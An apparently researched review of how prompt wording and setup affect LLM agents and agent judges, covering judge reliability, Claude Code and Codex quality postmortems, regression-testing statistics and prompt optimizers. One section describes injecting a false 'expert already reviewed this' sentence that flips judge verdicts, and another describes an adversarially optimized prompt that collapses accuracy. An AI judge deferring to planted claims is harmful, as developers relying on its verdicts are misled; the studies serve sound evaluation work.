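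DeepSeek V3.2 scored higher when it was allowed more steps to inspect the environment, especially when the original limit was tight. More reasoning helped less. DeepSeek V3.2 scored about the same with and without explicit reasoning, while GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. Repeated runs differed by one or two points, so the drop from medium to high may be chance.

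The judge's mistakes suggest why extra reasoning has little effect. In most of its failures, DeepSeek V3.2 called the right tools but misread their output or drew the wrong conclusion from correct evidence. One task was to move all files with duplicate content into a separate folder. The agent under evaluation left one copy of each file in place. The judge found all seven pairs, considered whether "all" meant both copies, called the agent's interpretation defensible and passed the run. The answer key required both copies to be moved. A more clearly worded task would probably have led the judge to a different grade from the same evidence.

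In another case, the judge correctly reported that a required file didn't exist, but the software recorded a pass. Shi and colleagues suspect that the judge ran out of tokens before giving its final verdict, or that the software extracted an earlier answer. A judge can thus fail where the refund agent's planner did, when a parser reads its output.

Shi and colleagues also rebuilt the judge in a ReAct scaffold. GPT-5 mini's score on broad web searches fell from 65.9 to 51.1, below the 60.8 it had achieved without tools. DeepSeek V3.2's score on presentation tasks rose from 83.1 to 95.2. With only 42 presentation trajectories, that rise is within the range expected from reruns, but GPT-5 mini's fall is larger than reruns would be expected to produce. The fall is also an exception to Shi and colleagues' conclusion that agent judges consistently beat LLM judges in both scaffolds. The experiment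 shows that a judge's setup matters, but not which part, because the new scaffold changed more than the wording of the judge's instructions.

### Retuning a judge's prompt

A developer can also divide the grading among several LLM judges. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (GPA stands for goal, plan and action), Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave each judge one kind of fault to look for, such as a poor plan or an incorrect tool call. The judges read the trajectory but had no tools. Experts had marked 281 faults in 59 runs. Six specialized judges together found 267 of them, while a single general judge found 154.

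Using six judges instead of one increases the chance of both finding a fault and raising a false alarm. Depending on the judge, 37% to 88% of reports matched a fault that the experts had marked. According to Jia and colleagues, some of the remaining reports identified real faults that the experts had missed, so these percentages probably understate how often the judges were right.

The study also compares three versions of each judge's prompt. The first contains only a general definition of the fault. The second adds a handwritten description of the agent and one or two examples. An automatic optimizer wrote the third. The table shows the share of marked faults that two of the judges found.

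| Judge | General definition | Handwritten additions | Optimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency | 57.9% | 83.6% | 88.8% |
| Plan quality | 33.3% | 52.4% | 76.2% |

The prompt evidently has a large effect on what the judge finds. But the gains don't measure sensitivity to wording, because the handwritten version adds information and the optimizer tunes the prompt to a particular dataset. There were only 14 plan-quality faults, so the optimizer's 24-point gain there is about three faults. This comparison also counts only faults found, so it would favor a prompt that made the judge report more faults.

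Another language model decided whether each judge had found a fault, and it was much stricter than human reviewers. For the same prompt, the reviewers credited the tool-calling judge with finding 96.9% of the marked faults, but the model credited it with only 78.6%. That 18-point difference is larger than many of the differences between prompts.

Jia and colleagues also had the judges grade the same runs five times. They measured agreement between the repetitions with Krippendorff's α:

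α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An α of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On coding tasks, the tool-calling judge had an α of 0.83, which fell to 0.54 after the optimizer rewrote the judge's prompt to find more faults. A second optimizer, which aimed to reduce variation between runs, raised it to 0.74. Jia and colleagues report this as a 38% improvement, but the judge was still less consistent than at the start. For another judge, which looks for wasted effort, the first optimizer raised α from 0.62 to 0.80.

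Changing a judge's prompt can change both its average verdict and how much its verdicts vary from run to run, so comparing two judge prompts requires repeated runs of both.

### One false sentence

A judge's prompt often contains more than a rubric, perhaps a note from an earlier reviewer or the result of a cheaper first check. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested judges that had tools and could check the result themselves. They added one sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the trajectory and confidently determined that it failed or succeeded, always the opposite of the judge's usual verdict.

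Four judges each graded every run three times without the sentence and three times with it, and the majority verdict counted. The harmful flip rate, the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong, reached 40% in the worst combination of judge and dataset. With a hedged remark, whose author admitted to only skimming the run, the rate was about 10%.

Brown and colleagues attribute every flip to the added sentence, but taking the majority of three runs doesn't remove all random variation. If each run is right 80% of the time, the majority is still wrong about 10% of the time, so a second set of runs without the sentence would also overturn some correct verdicts. Chance can't explain flip rates near 40%, but it could account for part of the effect of the hedged remark.

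In tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, telling the judge that a fault was present influenced it much more than telling it to check for one. Claims worded with "definitely" had more influence than claims worded with "might", and claims attributed to an expert had more than those attributed to an earlier LLM judge. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as unrelated text of equal length.

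All of these edits change the information given to the judge, since even "might" and "definitely" differ in meaning. Moving the sentence came closest to changing only its presentation. The sentence had roughly half as large an effect in the middle of the trajectory as in the system prompt. Position had no clear effect in the memory experiment by Chen, Bai and Yuille, but that experiment moved the advice to the bottom of every page description, where the agent kept seeing it.

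Brown and colleagues had three models classify the harmful flips by majority vote. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.7, was also one of the four judges. The models classified about 70% of the flips by the two Claude judges as cases where the judge reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it. In one example, the judge opened a database, confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, and then failed the run because the expert had failed it. The two open-weight judges more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence. The Claude judges flipped slightly more often in runs where they took more steps, but this correlation doesn't show that investigating made them more suggestible, since difficult cases may need more steps.

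Some deference is reasonable, because the judge can't know that the note is false. When the judge's original verdict was wrong, the note was true, and it led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to correct its verdict 30% of the time. A one-line instruction not to rely on earlier reviews reduced harmful flips from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced corrections from 30% to 12%. Deference is harder to defend in the database example, where the judge had already counted the rows.

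These experiments don't show how often an agent judge's verdict changes when its rubric is replaced with an equivalent one. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in which LLM judges without tools changed their verdicts with the order of the answers, which should make no difference. An agent judge could behave differently. A developer can measure the effect of the rubric with fairly little compute by grading the same recorded runs twice under each of two rubrics, because all the variation then comes from the judge.

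### Agents that accept wrong feedback

In some workflows, the agent drafts an answer, the judge criticizes it and the agent revises. *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge* (Ming, Ke et al., 2025) studied how such workflows behave when the judge is mistaken, biased or deliberately misleading. It found that even reasoning models accepted incorrect feedback on its benchmark, WAFER-QA, when the feedback came with supporting evidence.

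Suppose a judge reviews Dana's refund before the shop pays it and objects that the kettle is too old, quoting a 10-day limit from an outdated policy page. The refund agent had the right answer, but it refuses the refund because the objection looks well supported. An agent that never changed its answer would avoid this mistake, but it would also ignore every correct objection. The agent needs to check the quoted rule against the current one.

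Whether such a review helps depends on the judge's error rate. In a hypothetical case, the agent drafts the right outcome for 80 of 100 requests. The judge wrongly objects to 10% of those 80, and the agent drops the right outcome in 60% of the cases where this happens, which loses 4.8 correct outcomes. The judge also catches 70% of the 20 mistakes, and the agent fixes half of those caught, which gains 7, so the review adds 2.2 correct outcomes overall. If rewording the judge's prompt raised the rate of wrong objections from 10% to 20%, the loss would double to 9.6, and the shop would have 2.6 fewer correct outcomes than it would without the review.

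### How a rewording can reverse a ranking

Suppose the shop is choosing between two refund agents and has an LLM judge grade 100 runs of each. Agent A actually handles 80 requests correctly and agent B handles 77. The rubric includes the line "The agent must confirm the amount with the customer before paying." The developer rewords it, without changing its meaning, to "Before paying, the agent must have the customer confirm the amount."

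Agent A asks for confirmation briefly ("$48 to your card, OK?"), while agent B writes a full sentence. Under the new wording, the judge doesn't count A's question as a request for confirmation in four of its runs because the question is so short.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct runs | 80 | 77 |
| Original rubric: correct runs failed | 4 | 4 |
| Original rubric: incorrect runs passed | 3 | 3 |
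| **Original rubric: score** | **79** | **76** |
| Reworded rubric: correct runs failed | 8 | 4 |
| Reworded rubric: incorrect runs passed | 3 | 3 |
| **Reworded rubric: score** | **75** | **76** |

Only four of the 200 verdicts changed, a flip rate of 2%, but agent B now ranks first. The ranking reversed because all four changes affected the same agent. If the judge had become equally strict with both, the order would have survived. Let s be an agent's true success rate, m the share of correct runs that the judge fails, and f the share of incorrect runs that it passes. Then

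measured score = s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f

Suppose an evaluator agent fails a fraction m of correct runs and passes a fraction f of incorrect ones. If m and f are the same for both agents being compared, the measured gap in their success rates is the true gap multiplied by (1 − m − f). The gap shrinks, but the better agent still scores higher as long as m + f is below 1. On AJ-Bench's database tasks, DeepSeek V3.2 with tools failed 6% of the correct runs and passed 57% of the incorrect ones. At those rates, a true gap of three points would appear as about one point, which run-to-run variation could easily hide.

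Evaluators can treat agents unequally. In the study by Zhuge and colleagues, the experts' consensus was that GPT-Pilot met 44.8% of the requirements and OpenHands 42.9%. The LLM judge with access to the trajectories reversed this order, scoring them at 38.8% and 43.2%. The agent judge with the same access preserved it, with scores of 46.4% and 43.4%. The reversal came from changing the judge, not from rewording its prompt, but a rewording that shifted the agents' scores unequally could also reverse their order. The origin of a trajectory may matter too. Brown and colleagues note that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was harder to mislead than Claude Opus 4.7 on two datasets whose trajectories Sonnet had produced, which could reflect a bias toward its own outputs.

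An average flip rate doesn't show whether rewording the rubric affects one system more than another, so anyone comparing two systems with similar scores should report how often rewording changes the verdict for each. A sample of human verdicts for each system would also show whether the judge is harsher on one of them.

### When to use an agent judge

If ordinary software can check the outcome, the evaluation doesn't need a language model. The shop can compare the refund in its payment records with the $48 that Dana should receive, and the result won't depend on how a prompt is worded. A language model judge is useful when correctness is hard to state as a fixed rule, for example when evaluating whether the agent explained a refusal clearly.

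An LLM judge may be enough if everything relevant is in the text. You et al. compared judges on standard sets of answer pairs and found no consistent advantage for agent judges. On one set, one agent judge scored 83.7% and four others scored between 50% and 67%, while three ordinary reasoning models scored between 70% and 74%. The judges used different underlying models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools, but it gives no reason to expect tools to help with every kind of grading.

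You and colleagues identify two situations that call for an agent judge. In the first, the decisive evidence is in the state of a file, database or program, and the transcript doesn't show it. In the second, the judge needs a fact that isn't in its prompt or its training. The refund agent might write "I've refunded $48 to your card" after a payment call that failed silently. An LLM judge that sees only the conversation would probably pass this run, but an agent judge could look up the payment.

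*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) argues that a false pass is the most harmful error, because it certifies a broken agent without anyone noticing. It also points out that nobody should issue a real refund just to grade an agent, so the judge should be able to read a shop's records but not change them. Tools reduce false passes but don't eliminate them. On the database tasks, they lowered DeepSeek V3.2's false-pass rate from 70% to 57%, which is still far too high for a judge that decides alone whether an agent is ready for customers.

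An agent judge need not cost much more than an LLM judge. For the full evaluation, Zhuge and colleagues' agent judge cost about $31 and took two hours, while the LLM judge cost $30 and took 11 minutes. The experts spent 86.5 hours. Those are 2024 prices for small projects, and an agent judge that has to browse the web or operate office software will take more steps. The delay matters most when an agent has to wait for the verdict before continuing.

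## Evidence from deployed agents and release testing

Developers of live agents edit prompts for practical reasons, such as shortening replies or saving money. Tests before release or complaints afterwards show them whether an edit did harm. A few companies have published accounts of what went wrong.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the symptoms varied depending on when people used the product and which features they relied on. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

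| Change | Symptom | Time until the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort (March 4) | The agent seemed less intelligent | 34 days |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions (March 26) | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd tool choices | 15 days |
| Length limits in the system prompt (April 16) | Worse code | 4 days |

Anthropic had deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort because its tests showed slightly worse results but much shorter waits. It misjudged which its users would prefer, and restored the old default.

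The second change affected the agent's memory of its own session. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that on later turns the model can see why it made an edit. To save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Anthropic meant to delete the older reasoning once. A bug caused the software to keep deleting reasoning on every later turn, leaving the model with less and less record of why it had acted. Code reviews, automated tests and use by staff all missed the bug, which appeared only in sessions resumed after sitting idle. An unrelated change to the display also hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause.

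The third change added two sentences to the prompt instructing the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in its final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure their effect and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It then withdrew the two sentences.

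This is a well-documented case of a small prompt edit harming a live agent, but the edit added a new requirement, so it isn't evidence of sensitivity to wording. The limit may have done harm because text between tool calls stays in later prompts, where the model can use it as notes, but Anthropic didn't test that explanation. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the 3% comes from one of several evaluations and Anthropic doesn't say how many runs it involved. A similar drop in two models does make chance a less likely explanation. Anthropic adds that the sentences caused the harm in combination with other prompt changes.

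Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also plans to gradually release changes that might reduce quality, and to have more of its staff use the public version.

### Cases where the prompt was not to blame

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex in autumn 2025. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reports that the team found no single large cause. Evaluations covering two months of prompt changes showed no sign that these had contributed. The team also found that the software between Codex and the model had been adding two extra newlines around the tool descriptions, but concluded that they made no difference. The newlines are a rare example of a meaning-preserving edit in a deployed agent, though Tibo doesn't say how small an effect the team could have detected.

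Codex performed worse the more often it replaced a long conversation with a summary within one session, and a growing share of sessions used this feature. Some of the decline could reflect harder tasks, since long tasks need more summaries. OpenAI changed the software to avoid summarizing summaries and added a warning that advises users to keep conversations short. The team also found a bug in the software that constrains the model's output, which made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

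A fault outside the scaffold can produce the same symptoms as a bad prompt. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison quotes Anthropic's notice about a faulty upgrade to the software that runs its models. For 56.5 hours in August 2025, users of Opus 4.1 may have seen less intelligent answers, malformed responses and problems with tool calls.

Very large prompt edits can be harmless. Upsun, a cloud platform company, reports in *Prompts are the new legacy code* that it cut about 80% of its code-review agent's system prompt and removed all four of the agent's sub-agents. With Claude Opus 5, quality stayed the same and the cost per review fell by more than half. Upsun also says that Anthropic made a similarly large cut to the prompt Claude Code gives its newer models, and that scores on coding tests didn't fall. Adding two sentences therefore appears to have done more harm than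 removing most of the prompt, though on different models.

Upsun's test had only 25 handwritten cases, and at first the short prompt failed some that the long one had passed. Upsun judged five of these failures to be false alarms, because the long prompt had passed only thanks to a phrase that happened to match those cases, and removed them. That is reasonable if the cases were faulty, but it also makes the short prompt look better. If each prompt passes about 90% of 25 cases in a single run, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

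### Why these cases aren't a sample

The detailed accounts all concern coding tools, whose users are unusually well placed to notice and describe faults. Companies usually publish a postmortem only after many people have complained and engineers have found a cause. Postmortems therefore leave out most harmless edits, as well as damage that nobody traced to an edit. As a result, these cases can't show how often prompt edits hurt deployed agents, or even whether the published record overstates or understates how common such damage is.

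The confirmed failures provide little evidence about the effects of wording. They involved a new requirement, lost reasoning, repeated summaries, a lower effort setting and faults in the software around the model. None involved an agent performing worse after a developer reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

### How teams maintain and check prompts

Surveys give a broader picture than postmortems, but they record what teams do, not how often their edits fail. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and analyzed survey responses about 86 agents in production or pilot use. Respondents could skip questions, so the number of answers varies by question.

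| Practice | Share of agents | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| People write the prompts unaided | 34% | 53 |
| People write the prompts with a language model's help | 45% | 53 |
| An automatic optimizer writes the prompts | 9% | 53 |
| The agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 |
| The agent takes fewer than 5 steps before a person intervenes | 47% | 60 |
| People check the results | 74% | 31 |
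| An LLM judge checks the results | 52% | 31 |
| Fixed rules check the results | 42% | 31 |

Prompts written by hand tend to accumulate rules. Upsun describes an agent that looks for performance problems in software. It found a problem but didn't report it, because someone had added a narrow rule for an unrelated case and never removed it. The agent followed its instructions, so there was no error message to help the developers find the cause.

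Frequent human checks limit how far a mistake spreads. In the two-state model of an agent that derails and recovers, a person who intervenes every few steps raises the recovery rate. Many of these agents also do little planning that could be disrupted, because 16 of the 20 interviewed teams set the sequence of tasks in advance. Some teams limit the number of steps partly because planning is unpredictable. The experiments on agents that plan freely may therefore overstate the danger for a typical business agent of that period.

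However, 15 of the 20 teams had no fixed set of tasks with expected results. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. Without such a set, a small drop in performance after a prompt edit is hard to detect before release. Several teams also found that their prompts and tests had become tied to the behavior of one model, so a newer model could break a working agent. One team kept older models running for this reason.

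Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their own professional networks, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The researchers don't present the percentages as estimates for all deployed agents. The data come from April to November 2025, so the step counts in particular may be out of date.

### ServiceNow's test of small variations

Companies can test models before building agents on them. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, by Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026) at the software company ServiceNow, reports tests of 11 models on four office tasks: summarizing support cases, summarizing chats, answering questions from documents and filling in forms. A language model generated the material from 420 IT problems. Each task was a single model call, so the results apply to the underlying models rather than to complete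 agents.

"General" edits changed spelling, spacing, punctuation, capitals or tone, or paraphrased sentences. "Positional" edits moved parts of the prompt, and "format" edits asked for output in a format such as JSON. Two further groups translated the input. For each edit, the robustness score is

score = 1 − C × Q

The score is 1 − C × Q, where C is the share of responses whose content changed and Q is the share of those whose quality rating also changed. If an edit changes the content of 50 responses out of 100, and the quality rating of 15 of those 50, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. The score falls whether quality gets worse or better.

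As a baseline, the researchers also ran each unchanged prompt twice. Scores in the table are out of 100, and the last column is the baseline minus the average score for all five groups of edits.

| Model | Same prompt twice | General | Positional | Format | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.3 | 90.7 | 91.2 | 91.3 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.3 | 90.1 | 86.9 | 91.0 | 6.1 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 93.5 | 88.2 | 73.0 | 89.1 | 8.6 |
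| Ministral 3 8B | 98.3 | 92.5 | 78.9 | 89.5 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.8 | 76.2 | 63.3 | 74.5 | 27.9 |
| Average of all 11 | 94.3 | 85.5 | 76.3 | 84.0 | 12.9 |

Moving parts of the prompt had the largest average effect, but this average is uncertain because the positional scores of the two GPT OSS models varied widely between runs. The general edits, which are the closest to ordinary rewording, lowered the average score by about 9 points relative to the baseline, but they lowered GPT-5.2's score by less than 3.

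Bogavelli and colleagues report that small variations reduce performance by up to 40 percentage points. That figure matches Llama 3.1 8B's drop in consistency, rather than accuracy, from 92.8 to 53.4 under a demanding edit in which the input was in one language and the answer had to be in another.

They also conclude that a small model can be more robust than a much larger one, because Ministral 3 8B scored 2.1 points higher overall than GPT OSS 120B. But the overall scores of several models match an average that includes the baseline. Ministral ranks higher partly because it is very consistent when nothing changes. Its score drops more from the baseline than GPT OSS 120B's does.

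### Regression testing step by step

A regression test checks whether a new version of a program performs worse than the old one. Because agents vary between runs, *AgentAssay* makes this a statistical decision. The shop could test a new sentence in the refund agent's planner instructions as follows.

1. Change only that sentence, and keep the model, the tools and the contents of memory the same.
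2. Before running anything, choose the smallest fall in success that matters (δ), the acceptable chance of a false alarm (α) and the acceptable chance of missing a real fall (β).
3. Run both versions n times and count the successes.
4. Calculate how likely a fall at least as large as the observed one would be if the edit had done no harm. This probability is the p-value.
5. Fail the new version if the p-value is below α and the observed fall is at least δ. Pass it if the p-value is higher and there were enough runs to detect a fall of δ. Otherwise, call the result inconclusive.

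The shop then releases a version that passes and blocks one that fails, and a person decides about inconclusive results.

The number of runs needed for each version is

n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / δ²

Here p and q are the old and new success rates, δ is the difference between them, and the z values come from the normal distribution. With α at 5% and β at 20%, the first factor is (1.645 + 0.842)² ≈ 6.18. For a fall from 90% to 85%,

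n = 6.18 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.05² ≈ 538

The shop therefore needs about 1,076 runs in total across the two versions for an 80% chance of detecting the fall, and 1,492 for a 90% chance. Detecting a smaller fall would take many more runs.

| Fall in success | Runs per version for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 47 |
| 90% to 80% | 155 |
| 90% to 85% | 538 |
| 90% to 87% | about 1,400 |
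| 90% to 89% | about 11,600 |

This calculation does not hold under AgentAssay's decision rule, which requires an observed fall of at least δ. If δ is 5 points and the true fall is exactly 5 points, the observed fall will be smaller about half the time, so the rule will miss about half of such cases, however many runs there are. With 538 runs per version, a fall of about 3.3 points is statistically significant. The shop should therefore plan the number of runs around a fall of 5 points but set δ no higher than 3.

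AgentAssay also recommends at most 30 runs per scenario in routine release testing. With 30 runs of each version, the chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 85% is only about 15%. AgentAssay's experiments don't show that the method catches failures, because the success rate stayed at 100% throughout and nobody introduced a fault. Another test, which compares summaries of the agent's behavior, did detect differences, but a difference in behavior isn't necessarily a loss of quality.

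### Reducing the number of runs

The formula treats all runs as independent, but the shop can use the same requests for both versions. Suppose 7% of requests succeed only with the old prompt and 2% succeed only with the new one. That is also a net fall of 5 points, but about 220 requests, each run once per version, are now enough for an 80% chance of detecting it. More requests are needed if outcomes flip more often between runs.

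Another option is to check the results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough. If the shop already knows that the old version succeeds 90% of the time, AgentAssay's sequential formulas imply an average of about 120 runs if the new version is just as good and 160 if it succeeds 85% of the time. In practice, the shop has to estimate the old rate too, and it can reuse that estimate only as long as the model and everything else stay the same.

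### When the tests themselves make mistakes

An unreliable judge increases the number of runs needed. Zhang, Arvin and colleagues at Amazon had three evaluation tools grade the same recorded runs several times, so any variation came from the grading (*Comparative Evaluation of Agent Assessment Frameworks*, 2026). The runs came from two agents that analyze supply-chain data in a research setting. Strands Evals gives an LLM judge the full record of a run, PromptFoo gives it mainly the agent's response, and Agenta applies fixed text comparisons.

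All five repetitions gave the same verdict in 82% of cases with Strands and 92% with PromptFoo. Zhang and colleagues conclude that LLM judges aren't reliable enough to approve or block releases automatically. Their conclusion is convincing for a release process in which one failed case blocks the new version, but a process that compares success rates over hundreds of runs can tolerate some random errors because they partly cancel out.

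Agenta never changed its verdict, but consistent verdicts can still be wrong. In a second test, it flagged all 72 cases, although only 33 contained a failure. Strands found 30 of the failures and raised 4 false alarms, while PromptFoo found 29 and raised 19. Access to the full record mattered most for detecting wrong tool use, where Strands found 89% of the failures and PromptFoo found 11%. The tools also exposed nine failures that the human reviewer had first marked as passes.

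If a judge made errors at Strands's rates, a fall from 90% to 85% would be measured as a fall from about 82% to 78%. Detecting this smaller difference would take about 1,230 runs per version instead of 538. The extra runs aren't needed for a refund agent when software can check the payment records.

More runs don't help if no test covers the broken behavior. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) generates tests for the conditions in an agent's policy. For the refund agent, such tests might include refund requests made 29 and 31 days after delivery, on either side of the 30-day limit. The researchers planted eight policy faults in an airline agent and eight in a retail agent. The tests caught all eight in the airline agent but only four in the retail agent. An earlier method, with fewer than a third as many tests, caught five in the airline agent and two in the retail agent. Coverage was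 also the problem in Claude Code's idle sessions, since repeating a test that never resumes an old session wouldn't have exposed the bug.

### Testing every prompt edit

The cost of thorough testing depends mainly on the agent. A full pass over Upsun's 25 cases cost $7 with the short prompt, or about $0.28 per run, so 1,076 runs would cost about $300. AgentAssay assumes $5 to $15 for a complex run with a leading model. At that rate, the same number of runs would cost between $5,400 and $16,000, which a team that edits its prompts every day is unlikely to pay for each edit.

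Frequent testing also produces false alarms, since with α at 5%, about one in 20 harmless edits will look harmful. Small losses can accumulate too. Ten edits that each lower success by one percentage point would reduce it from 90% to 80%, but a test designed to detect a 5-point fall would probably pass most of them. Comparing the current version with one from several months earlier would make the total loss easier to detect.

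A team can reserve the full test for edits to safety rules, payments or the format that another component reads, and test minor edits together. If the combined version does worse, the team can test the edits separately. A gradual release supplies more runs at little extra cost. If the shop uses the new prompt for 2% of 50,000 requests, it gets 1,000 real runs to compare with the old version, provided it can tell which refunds were correct. But any mistakes will affect some customers, so the shop needs to be able to reverse wrong refunds and restore the old prompt quickly.

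## Attempts to reduce the sensitivity

In their survey, Wang and colleagues suggested finding better wording for fragile prompts, either by manual trial and error or by having GPT write them. Later work has also tried to make agents tolerate poorer wording, by checking the text that passes between components or by changing how the model is trained. Most trials of these remedies measured whether the average score rose, but a higher average doesn't mean that results depend less on wording.

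### Trial and error

People still write the prompts for most of the agents in the survey by Pan and colleagues. Revising a prompt by trial and error can fix a particular failure. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes agents that got stuck in loops because their prompts told them to use tools that the test environment didn't provide. A polite instruction at the end of the prompt didn't stop the loops, but a firmer one at the top of the section on resources did.

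It works less well as a search for one wording that suits every request. Suppose wording A of the planner's instructions gets Dana's refund right and another customer's wrong, while wording B does the reverse. Both are right half the time, so choosing between them gains nothing, yet each customer's result depends entirely on the wording. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measured how common this pattern is:

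interaction share = 1 − (best-to-worst gap for the whole dataset) / (average best-to-worst gap for single questions)

The share is 100% in the example above and 0% if the same wording is best for every question. It averaged 54% across 11 test sets and four models of up to 8 billion parameters, which answered each question in a single call. Picking the best wording for a dataset would therefore have addressed less than half of the effect of wording.

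Repeatedly revising a prompt can also fail to improve results. Wahi's team changed the scoring instructions of an LLM judge that rated code from 1 to 5 over four rounds of revision. The judge matched the reference rating for 25 of 54 code directories at the start, and for 23 to 25 after each round. The count rose to 28 only when the team asked the judge to explain its rating before giving it. That gain is small, and a model had supplied 39 of the reference ratings.

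### Optimizing several prompts together

Automatic prompt writing has advanced much further. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents an optimizer for systems with several prompts. The optimizer could be applied to the refund agent.

1. The developer supplies the agent, past requests with known outcomes and a limit on the number of runs. GEPA sets some requests aside for validation and scores the original agent on each one.
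2. GEPA picks a version of the agent to improve. It considers only versions that have the best score on at least one validation request, drops any that another version matches or beats everywhere, and favors those that lead on many requests.
3. It picks one component, taking each in turn. If this is the planner, GEPA runs the agent on a few requests and records what the planner received and wrote, along with the grader's comments, such as "refund issued before the identity check".
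4. A language model reads the planner's prompt and these records, then writes a new prompt.
5. GEPA reruns the same few requests. If the score improves, it tests the new version on all the validation requests and adds it to the pool. Otherwise it discards the version.
6. When the runs are used up, GEPA returns the version with the highest average validation score.

The second step can keep a prompt that handles damaged goods unusually well even if its average score is mediocre, so that later versions can build on it. On four tests with Qwen3 8B, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the optimizer always improved the prompt with the best average.

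The next table gives average scores over six tests, including mathematics and questions that require several searches. MIPROv2 is an earlier optimizer that looks for good combinations of instructions and worked examples.

| Optimizer | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GEPA needed about 1,800 to 7,100 runs per test with Qwen3 8B. The prompts it generated for that model also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average to 62.0, which is encouraging given Wang and colleagues' concern that different models need different prompts.

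These gains are in score, and an optimizer that selects prompts only by score may choose a fragile one. Suppose one prompt scores 90% as written but 75% after a paraphrase, and another scores 87% either way. GEPA would return the first. However, GEPA's long, detailed prompts might be less sensitive to paraphrasing than short ones because they leave less to interpretation. Researchers could test this by paraphrasing the original and optimized prompts and comparing the excess flip rates.

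Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, rewarding it for lowering accuracy. It could add irrelevant facts to a prompt but not contradict the task. The resulting prompt, which mentioned honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, cut GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 76% to 10% on 30 competition mathematics problems, each attempted five times. Most replies ended with a copy of the answer placeholder instead of an answer. This is a worst case found by deliberate search, and much of the loss was a formatting failure, but it shows that a few irrelevant sentences can still make a fairly recent model fail.

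Newer optimizers also aim to improve performance. *JTPRO* (2026) edits an agent's main prompt and its tool descriptions together, moving conventions that several tools share, such as date formats, into the main prompt. This leaves fewer copies that could contradict one another, but a later edit to the shared line affects every tool. *MASPO* (2026) rewrites the prompts of cooperating agents while preserving each agent's role. *CEPO* (2026) rewrites one agent's prompt using examples of its failures and instructs the optimizing model to avoid fixes that apply only to single cases.

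#### Unreliable gains

In *MAS-PromptBench*, Bai and Shi (2026) adapted GEPA and MIPRO to teams of agents. GEPA changed scores by −16 to +24 percentage points, depending on the task and the team's structure. The average gain was 4.2 points for a single agent and between −0.5 and 2.3 points for the four team structures. On two of the tests, the average gain fell from 2.4 points with two agents to −2.1 with ten.

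Bai and Shi kept the new prompts only if they beat the originals on 25 validation examples. The prompts behind the 16-point loss had passed that check, so 25 examples are evidently too few. The individual results are also noisy. On HotpotQA, a team whose members all exchange messages gained 12 points in one experiment and lost 2 in another.

An optimizer can also overfit a prompt to its training tasks. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) applied GEPA twice to a command-line agent. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195, and the new text was organized as lessons from particular tasks. After the first round, the agent succeeded in 54.5% of runs on a test set that included new tasks, compared with 56.8% for the original agent. They interpret this drop as overfitting. The percentages fit 24 and 25 successes in 44 runs, a difference of one, so the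 prompt's contents are better evidence of overfitting than the score. The best optimizer in the comparison was their own company's product, which rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already do.

### When the optimizer follows a wrong score

Wahi's team ran prompt optimizers on contract review, compliance checks and code assessment for several months. In one case, a bug in the software that turned reviewers' comments into labels caused it to label a contract compliant although required tax clauses were missing. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge counted this as a false alarm, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. The agent then matched the labels more often but became worse at its job. An optimizer could similarly delete the refund agent's 30-day rule if someone had mislabeled a few correct refusals.

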